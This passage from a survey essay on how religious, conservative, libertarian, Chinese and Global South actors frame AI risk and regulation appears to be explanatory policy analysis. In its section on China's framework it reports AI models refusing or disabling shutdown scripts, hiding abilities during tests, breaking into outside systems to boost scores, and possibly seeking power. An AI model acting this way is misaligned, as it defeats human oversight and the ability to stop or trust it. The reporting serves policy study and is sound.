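Safety researchers have done the least work on weak states. Models of misuse usually start with an attacker and include little about whether the authorities can respond. Bales comes closer by describing governments exhausted by one cyberattack after another, but only as one part of a much larger crisis. A regulator may decline for years as jobs go unfilled and reports go unread, which is harder to fit into a threat model than a coup with a culprit and a moment when it succeeds. Bullock's training in public administration probably helps explain why the paper covers this danger, but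 it offers only a sketch. A proper model would have to show which agencies fail first, how one failure leads to another, and how much staff and money would prevent it. For the tax office, that might mean estimating how many AI-written appeals it could handle in a month before it had to start giving in.

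## Conservative, religious and libertarian accounts of AI risk

The American right has long feared an overpowerful state, and some of its best-known technology investors now apply that fear to AI regulation. Many other conservatives want more regulation because they worry about what chatbots do to children or about machines making decisions that only a person should make. These accounts mostly come from outside the AI safety community, in which a survey by Berg and colleagues found hardly any conservatives. They also contradict one another so often that there is no single conservative view of AI.

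### The Catholic account

The Catholic Church has one of the most developed religious accounts. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, describes intelligence as an essential part of how God created humans in his image. AI researchers usually define intelligence by the tasks a system can do, whereas *Antiqua et Nova* treats it as belonging to someone with a body, relationships and a conscience. The document accepts that AI can simulate some human reasoning very quickly but, as LaPresse (2025) reports, denies that AI can replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships.

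Harm begins when people lose sight of this difference. A system that answers well and never gets tired can start to look like a friend, or like an authority wiser than any person. People then turn to it when they are lonely, face a moral problem or want to avoid responsibility for a decision. They get less practice at friendship and judgment, and life-changing decisions may end up with nobody responsible for them. As the Italian news agency 9colonne summarizes it, the resulting advice is that people shouldn't treat AI as a person, deify it or use it to replace human contact.

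The Vatican authors would share the religious conservative's objection to the invented tax office. They quote Pope Francis's warning that algorithms must not exclude mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change. On the Catholic view, only a person can forgive, so the agents wouldn't be showing mercy even if a developer trained them to be lenient exactly as often as human officials are.

This pathway is new because the harm lies in handing over the judgment, and no test of the system's decisions could detect it. Its threshold is also unusually low, because treating even one person as a set of data is already a wrong. The evidence is mostly scripture and philosophy. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, notes that the press focused on the call for regulation, although much of the text is about what a human being is. Readers who reject the theology can still accept the weaker claim that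 someone must be answerable for every serious decision. But human officials can be slow and unmerciful. If a human appeal took three years and an AI appeal took a day, many taxpayers would find the quick answer more respectful.

The Vatican's other warnings concern known pathways to harm. Like unions, it warns that AI can deskill workers and subject them to surveillance, but it also considers work part of a person's calling, so a generous income wouldn't fully make up for losing work. It says the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival deserves serious attention, though it raises this in a passage about weapons. Its remedy follows the principle of subsidiarity, under which the smallest group able to handle a problem should do so. It therefore asks for responses at every level of society, including from individual users and families.

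Pope Leo XIV has made AI a central concern. After his election in May 2025, he said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the Industrial Revolution, and he compared AI to that upheaval. In a January 2026 message, he warned that overly affectionate chatbots can shape people's emotions without their noticing. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, he urges the world to "disarm" AI, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the encyclical's presentation in May 2026, and church leaders have been meeting Silicon Valley executives for almost a decade. So the Vatican developed its account of AI in contact with the industry, though that account differs greatly from a company's safety framework.

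### Children, companions and community

American social conservatives start from the family. In their usual threat model, a company earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot, so it designs a companion that flatters them and is always available. A lonely teenager comes to prefer the companion to other teenagers, who are less agreeable, and never learns to deal with people who disagree or want something in return. If this happens to enough young people, there will be fewer marriages and children, and emptier churches and clubs.

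The first steps have the best evidence. At a hearing held by Republican senator Josh Hawley in September 2025, parents described how their teenage sons had confided in chatbots before dying by suicide. The parents blame the companies, but a few cases can't show how often chatbots make a crisis worse. The later steps are mostly speculation. In a 2024 survey of 2,000 American adults under 40 by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, only 1 percent said they had an AI friend, though a quarter thought AI could replace real-life romance. AI companions have since become much more common among teenagers.

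In a four-week experiment with 981 adults, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialized less (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). This is only weak evidence that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Safety researchers have described parts of this pathway, including emotional reliance on chatbots and AI-made culture that no longer serves people. Social conservatives also worry about the effect on communities. An AI companion could be harmless to every user and still leave a town with fewer people willing to coach a team or visit a sick neighbor. Company frameworks have no threshold for this effect, and it would be hard to write one. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions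 for minors, which would protect children but would not address their use by lonely adults.

Evangelicals have a further reason to judge risks differently. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, signed by dozens of leaders. The signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but said they did not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or supplant humanity. Someone who believes this literally has little reason to expect AI to cause human extinction, though AI could still do terrible harm. But this belief doesn't determine anyone's politics. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, both supporters of President Trump, urged him to promote useful AI tools but not autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows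 how to control.

### Accounts from other religions

Religious leaders have also issued joint statements, which reveal less about how their views differ. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which a Vatican academy launched with Microsoft and IBM in 2020, now has Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu signatories. Its principles, such as transparency and impartiality, are similar to those in almost any secular code.

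The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), asks whether a technology reduces suffering, which Buddhists trace to craving and to the illusion of a separate self. On that view, an assistant that gives people everything they ask for could harm them by strengthening their cravings. This challenges much alignment research, which treats satisfying the user's wishes as the goal. Muslim writers often draw on the traditional aims of Islamic law, which include protecting faith, life, intellect, family and property. A chatbot that made students stop thinking would directly threaten the aim of protecting intellect, whether or not anyone lost a job.

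### The state, the censor and the cartel

Libertarians and much of the technology-minded right think the main danger comes from the people who would control AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues this in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), drawing on the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that two very different groups supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted no legal competition. Andreessen thinks some supporters of AI regulation are as sincere as the Baptists, but that large AI companies, like the bootleggers, support it for their own gain and will end up writing the rules.

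In this scenario, warnings of catastrophe persuade a government to license AI developers. Small companies can't afford a license, and developers stop releasing models that anyone can download. Most people then learn, write and argue through systems supplied by a few firms that depend on the government's approval, and officials can pressure those firms to suppress opinions they dislike. David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's main adviser on AI, has said that the danger looks more like *1984* than *The Terminator*.

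This camp points to past industries that shaped their own regulation and to political bias in existing models. In 2024, Google's Gemini drew Vikings and America's founders as people of other races, apparently because developers had tried to make its pictures more diverse. Trump cited this failure in a July 2025 order requiring federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The Gemini episode shows that a company can build its values into a widely used product, but it does not show that regulation caused the company to do so. The order should worry libertarians because it lets officials decide which models count as neutral.

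Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor already covers much of this, as the pathway in which the state grows too strong for society. Libertarians add that safety measures can themselves cause harm, which most threat models in AI safety ignore. In interviews and lectures in 2025, the investor Peter Thiel gave this idea a religious form, suggesting that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about existential risk and promising peace and safety under a world government. Thiel offers little evidence that fear of AI is leading to such a government, but a treaty strict enough to stop every secret AI project would need intrusive monitoring that somebody would control.

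### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive proposed this kind of regulation in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI. He wants developers to slow down but not pause, because a pause might let authoritarian states build the technology first and would deprive people of its benefits. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and warned that commercial competition makes these risks worse. His case for legislation resembles Carlsmith's point about incentives.

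In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the plan's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

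Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with the law costs $30 million a year, a lab with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a startup with $60 million would spend half. Sacks added that such rules can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

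This objection depends on which models the law covers. Amodei proposes rules for frontier AI, so a startup that adapts a small model might pay nothing. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify. The safety advocates' worry is reasonable, and it makes Sacks's worry more plausible, because it would give legislators a reason to extend the rules to smaller companies later.

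Other conservatives question the motives of AI companies that ask for regulation. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the Patriot Post asks who would benefit most from the rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, stresses that Amodei proposed the rules himself and reports that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. The Patriot Post had already objected in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that companies wanted an exemption from antitrust law so they could form a cartel. The suspicion also appears outside the right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favors regulation but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

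Anthropic has a stake in the rules, but that doesn't show they are bad. Amodei shares part of the worry. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranks AI companies as a risk just after authoritarian governments, because they control data centers, have expertise and can influence millions of users. It matters more whether the plan would protect Anthropic's lead. A waiting period that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, while one that applied only to the most advanced models would help rivals catch up.

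Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports that Sacks has also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic has slowed down a little. It delayed training its next model by six weeks and promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI until 14 days after training, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants Congress to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise almost laughably inadequate. Amodei can answer that competition is why the law must bind everyone, but a company that fears losing control of AI could still wait longer than two weeks.

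Sacks would instead rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm that a product causes (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that safety is the developers' job and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Product liability works for many of the harms that social conservatives describe, because a grieving family can identify the product and the company. It works badly for catastrophes, because no AI company could pay for a trillion dollars of damage and a lawsuit can't restore control once people have permanently lost it.

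So far the Trump administration has mostly relied on AI companies themselves. In September 2026 six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

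### Alliances and splits

Some on the right have allied with the AI safety community. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Sanders and Casar, who are on the left, later proposed a ban as well.

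Such different people could agree partly because the statement's short introduction lists several concerns (economic obsolescence, lost freedom, lost dignity, national security and extinction), and a signatory needs to believe in only one of them. Hawley has accepted more of the misalignment model than most of his party. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing, including for loss of control.

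The deepest split has been within the right. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, a plan that much of the technology industry supported. Bannon and many social conservatives fought it, partly because it threatened state laws protecting children, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The alliance with AI safety could also end if researchers solved alignment. Many safety researchers would then be willing to build superintelligence, but someone who objects to machines judging people would not. Even now, the two sides may want incompatible remedies. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Thiel thinks a global authority strong enough to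 enforce that agreement would be the greater danger.

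## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

An international agreement on advanced AI would need China's participation, and China's government has its own account of what could go wrong. The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest statement of that account. A Chinese standards committee first published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks, from biased training data to an AI that competes with people for control.

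*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains who produced the framework. Sheehan and Singer study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released version 2.0 with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response center. Both belong to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The framework's acknowledgments list government-linked institutes, universities, research laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

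The framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

### Three classes of risk

TC260 calls flaws in the technology "inherent" risks, such as models nobody can explain and training data an attacker has poisoned. "Application" risks arise when people use AI carelessly or maliciously, for example to break into networks or fake a video. "Derivative" risks are the wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on electricity supplies. These classes roughly match the older division into accidents, misuse and structural risk, except that TC260 puts an AI escaping human control among the derivative risks.

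Commentators disagree about whether the derivative class was new in version 2.0. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, says version 1.0 already had all three classes. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, says version 2.0 introduced the derivative class. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European standards office in China, says the same.

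Jiang and SESEC are right that TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has only two classes of risk, but it already includes some of the contents of the later third class. It lists disruption of the "traditional social order" and AI seizing control from humans as ethical risks of applications. It has nothing on the electricity that data centers use or on students losing their creativity.

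Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale. In the invented tax office, a model would get a low grade for telling visitors the opening hours and a much higher one for deciding every appeal in the country. Because TC260 counts scale, its grading could in principle catch harm that accumulates slowly, which company thresholds tend to miss. But Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather general and "a bit bureaucratic", and regulators in each sector would still have to adapt it.

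### Four warnings and their remedies

TC260 pairs risks with technical countermeasures, which makes it possible to see how far its experts have thought each one through.

The passage on labor uses Marxist vocabulary. According to Jiang's quotations, AI is changing the "forces and relations of production", and as capital, technology and data become more important, "the value of labor is weakened" and demand for traditional labor falls markedly. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in their gradual model, but as something that could happen. TC260 describes it as already happening, a stronger claim than the mixed evidence from American and Norwegian employment records supports. Version 1.0 mentioned only changing views on employment.

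Sheehan and Singer describe countermeasures for the other three risks but none for lost work. The technical measures in version 1.0 didn't include one either. This omission is probably to be expected from a cybersecurity committee.

The framework warns that a flaw in a popular open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and that criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. Its countermeasure is a statement that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened", a response Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. China's position is awkward because its developers are leading publishers of open models. In version 1.0, TC260 had also recommended open-source technology as a remedy for a different risk, that other countries might disrupt the supply chain with export restrictions.

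TC260 worries that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The knowledge could come from a model's broad training data or through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. One proposed countermeasure, also recommended in version 1.0, is to keep sensitive data out of training. This might work for knowledge from training data, but it does nothing about documents the system retrieves later.

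The passage on loss of control is the closest to Western AI safety. TC260 says it cannot rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on self-awareness in any deep sense. It also explains why a system might seek power, whereas the passage Jiang quotes doesn't explain why greater intelligence would lead to a struggle with humanity.

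TC260 wants people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and it calls for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. These controls would help against a malfunction, but a power-seeking system would try to disable them. A year later, TC260 cited reports of models that had changed or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down.

### What the regulator sees and what it leaves out

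TC260's parent agency regulates what people can read and post online, and control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, according to Sheehan and Singer. Version 1.0 accordingly lists threats to "ideological security", along with "cognitive warfare", in which AI-made news and social media bots shape public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. American libertarians have almost the opposite threat model. They see harm in a chatbot's refusal to discuss a banned subject, which a Chinese regulator would consider a working safeguard.

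The emphasis on social order is closer to the concerns of American social conservatives. Jiang quotes warnings that AI could upend conventional views on employment, childbirth and education, and that humanlike products could make users emotionally dependent. Both sides fear that people will stop forming families. The Chinese text presents this mainly as a threat to stability, while the American conservatives also talk about loneliness and faith.

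Geography also affects what counts as a risk. TC260 treats export restrictions as a safety risk because all Chinese developers have to worry about losing access to foreign chips and software, while an American official might defend the same restrictions as a safety measure. Version 1.0 also directed Chinese developers to follow export controls when they supply models abroad. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, analyzed new Chinese export controls on AI.

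Version 1.0 treats government departments as regulators and as users who need to be careful. It says they should assess risks before adopting AI, keep it under human control, record when staff reject its decisions and be able to switch quickly to human methods. This is good advice, and the RAND researchers who later studied the erosion of human agency recommended something similar. But the advice assumes that officials mean well. Version 1.0 also warns that AI could sort people by behavior and social status and so cause systematic discrimination, but it doesn't say who might do the sorting.

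The minister's order to audit opposition donors could pass every test of human control, because those tests don't cover which humans are in control or who can restrain them. Relatedly, Sheehan and Singer write that an AI escaping human control would also escape the party's control.

There is evidence that this missing pathway is real. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app directed officers to investigate people for lawful behavior such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. Chinese officials describe their policies there as counterterrorism. A committee under the Cyberspace Administration could hardly list such a system as a danger to citizens, so in this case the drafters' institutional position explains the omission better than their training does.

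### A comparison with Google DeepMind

Western companies' frameworks also leave out governments that abuse AI, but their lists of risks are much shorter. Google DeepMind announced the third version of its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*) and updated it in April 2026. In the table below, TC260's column covers all three versions of its framework.

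| Danger | TC260 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, combined with automated AI research since April 2026 |
| Influence on beliefs | Yes, including threats to ideology | Yes, for severe manipulation |
| Discrimination | Yes | No |
| Lost work | Yes | No |
| Emotional dependence | Yes | No |
| Use of electricity, land and water | Yes | No |
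| Foreign export restrictions | Yes | No |

The two documents serve different purposes, so the longer list isn't necessarily better. Google DeepMind's governs one company's models, while TC260's gives regulators, standards bodies and companies across China a common list of risks to watch. Sheehan and Singer say a key question is how the party ranks those risks. The list can include warnings about both childbirth and bioweapons without anyone having decided which deserves more funding.

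They also differ in who does the checking. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster CNR, an official at a government research institute describes a Chinese system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. This gives companies less room to excuse themselves, but it offers no protection when the regulator is the problem.

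### Version 3.0 and the standards of 2026

TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, says the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical center of the Cyberspace Administration helped write this version. It keeps the three classes of risk, but most of the new material concerns AI agents. TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) devotes about nine pages of the Chinese text to an appendix on managing agents and little more than one page to countermeasures for all derivative risks.

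This version gives more evidence for loss of control than the passage about sudden leaps. TC260 cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. It doesn't discuss Summerfield and colleagues' objection that an experiment's setup can produce such behavior. The break-ins are the strongest example because several companies have confirmed that their models carried them out. TC260 also describes agents that decide to attack a system while pursuing a legitimate task, which is a more precise threat than an AI that becomes self-aware and seeks power.

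In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that the speed and direction of this improvement might exceed what humans can foresee and control. TC260 also compares open and closed models more evenly than before. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't repair every copy. With a closed model, one company sets the rules and outsiders struggle to audit them. The point about closed models is fair, but it also suits China, whose companies publish many open models.

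Like its predecessors, version 3.0 is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Earlier versions had practical effects. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for AI safety standards. The plan included rules on labeling AI-generated content, which had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. It also issued guidelines that month on classifying and responding to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

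Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in 2026. The popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, prompted several government agencies to issue warnings, and officials began work on standards for agents. CAICT, a state think tank that tests models, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. Chinese experts have also drafted AI laws, but these are proposals, not government bills.

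Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical center, told the state broadcaster that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Without such testing, regulators would struggle to measure compliance with safety standards and enforce them.

### Diplomacy, domestic policy or sincere concern

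Some evidence suggests that China wrote the framework for foreign readers. All three versions have an English text, and TC260 presented the first as a way to carry out the government's Global AI Governance Initiative. State media promoted version 2.0 in similar terms, for example in the Science and Technology Daily article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). An official explaining version 3.0 likewise stressed China's help for AI development in the Global South.

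Some American analysts doubt that China is serious about AI safety diplomacy. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst named Hart says Beijing used safety talks during the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States, and often sent diplomats who lacked technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, sees little willingness in China to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety. Both may be right about negotiations, but a government that distrusts a treaty with its main rival can still want to control its own companies.

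Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly a roadmap for domestic policy. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, and at the UN General Assembly the following week China announced a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. Even stronger evidence is that earlier guidance was turned into standards, including a labeling rule, which wouldn't be needed if the guidance were meant only to impress foreign audiences.

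It is harder to tell how worried Chinese leaders are about the most extreme risks. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo, warned in 2025 that AI could escape control by improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. Yet Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control of artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* concludes that the government has opened AI safety for discussion but has not made up its mind about it.

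Concordia AI reports that by September 2026 the regulator was flagging both loss of control and biological risks. But version 3.0 still calls innovation the first priority, and because the framework is voluntary, it can't make a developer give up a profitable model. A binding rule that delayed a leading Chinese model, or kept its weights private, would be much better evidence of sincere concern. Chinese companies have taken some steps of this kind, including a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's 2026 briefs. For now, the domestic reading has the most evidence, and it is compatible with a good deal of real worry among the experts who wrote the framework.

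### Chinese researchers with other models

Some of those experts have published threat models of their own. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose that safety should advance as fast as capability, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. They work mainly at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One of them, Wang Yingchun, later wrote an official commentary on version 2.0 that described humanity's long-term survival as one of the framework's concerns.

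In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks that resembles Western company policies more than it resembles TC260's list. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models should not cross, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests leading models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Unlike a general warning about AI seeking power, such results give a regulator something to act on.

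Industry researchers take a more practical approach. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January report from the think tank CAICT, argues that the AI industry can grow sustainably only if companies build safety into development, and aims to give them a plan for doing so.

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, the party's training academy, is more pessimistic and uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for AI's worst case. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025) argues that existing approaches look at how a failure unfolds and what damage it does, but neglect who is responsible beforehand and what later generations inherit. The inherited harms include energy consumption, "ethical debt" and the breakdown of social bonds. Weng recommends planning for the worst case, building in redundancy and making algorithms, data flows and interactions with users transparent. Officials also concealed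 bad news about Chernobyl, and these transparency rules wouldn't apply to officials.

A model by Li Zewei, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing gives state capacity a more explicit role. Fang is a computer scientist often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* borrows from ecology and treats generative AI as a source of stress on society, much as an ecologist might treat a pollutant in a lake. The danger depends on how faithful the system's output is, how far it has spread and how readily people believe it, and how well administrators can steer it. The paper applies the model to AI that assists doctors, where informal use matters because doctors may consult a chatbot their hospital never approved.

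The attention to administrators adds to the limited research on weak states, but it leaves out the other danger Acemoglu and Robinson describe in *The Narrow Corridor*, a state too powerful for society to control. Administrators who can trace which doctors consult a chatbot could also trace which citizens ask it about politics, and none of the model's three dimensions covers that risk.

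## The New Delhi summit and AI risk seen from the Global South

In February 2026, China, the United States and nearly ninety other countries endorsed a declaration on AI in New Delhi. The summit that produced it was the fourth in an international series on AI and the first held in the Global South, a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many of these countries worry that they will miss the benefits of AI, or get them only on terms set by a few foreign companies.

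The summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England as the AI Safety Summit, where about 100 participants discussed dangers from the most advanced models. The Seoul meeting in May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. In February 2025 France held an "AI Action Summit". The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) covered public-interest AI and energy use, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. India named its 2026 summit in New Delhi the "AI Impact Summit". In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) see the move from safety to action to impact as a dilution of the original purpose. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the New Delhi summit more of a trade show than a policy conference, although some panels discussed safety testing.

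### What the New Delhi Declaration contains

News reports disagree about how many countries signed the declaration, partly because more kept joining and some reports counted organizations as countries. On February 21, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organizations had signed. Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gives this breakdown, but its headline counts all 88 as countries. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

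The list includes Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. Nigeria, South Africa, Pakistan and Argentina are missing. The declaration has seven pillars, each with at least one voluntary scheme or guide.

| Pillar | What goes with it |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on wider access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses for other countries to copy |
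| Secure and trusted AI | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |

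The signatories mostly "take note" of these schemes. The declaration has no targets, deadlines or funding, and nobody checks whether a country has done anything. This helps explain why so many governments could sign it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, but his government endorsed the declaration.

AI companies made their own voluntary commitments to publish anonymized, aggregated data on how people use their systems (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026) and to test models in more languages and settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the language commitment as the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it. That commitment is the only summit result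 that resembles a safety test. The declaration doesn't contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety".

### The threat model behind the declaration

The declaration proposes remedies without saying what could go wrong, but research and commentary around the summit describe much of the threat model. Suppose the invented tax office belongs to a small country that wants to buy its AI agents from an American company.

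The company may decide that the country is too small to serve, while businesses and governments elsewhere become more efficient. If it does sell the agents, they may work badly in the main local language and mistake a family loan in a shopkeeper's notes for undeclared income. Within a few years the office has dismissed most of its examiners and runs everything on the company's servers. The company can then double its price, or its home government can order it to stop the service. Local officials correct the agents' mistakes every day, and the company uses these corrections to improve a product it sells elsewhere. The agents might bring in an extra $20 million a year in tax while the license fee rises to $25 million.

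The evidence is strongest for failures in local languages. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports preliminary findings from the UN's scientific panel on AI, including machine translations of "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The panel also found that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities in English and still mistranslate a word like this in a rural clinic.

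Dependence on foreign suppliers is easy to document, but it is harder to say how often it leads to harm. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) describes American and Chinese companies' expansion in Africa, including Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in data centers, as something like a "digital land grab". An example from outside AI shows what a cutoff could look like. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. A small country's tax office might not get its services back as quickly as a company with good lawyers in a large market.

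Brookings argues that most countries can't build everything from chips to models themselves, and recommends that they identify where they depend on others and spread their purchases among several suppliers. The United States now promotes "sovereign" AI systems that keep a country's sensitive data within its borders but run on American chips, cloud services and models. This would protect the data, but the supplier could still stop selling the chips.

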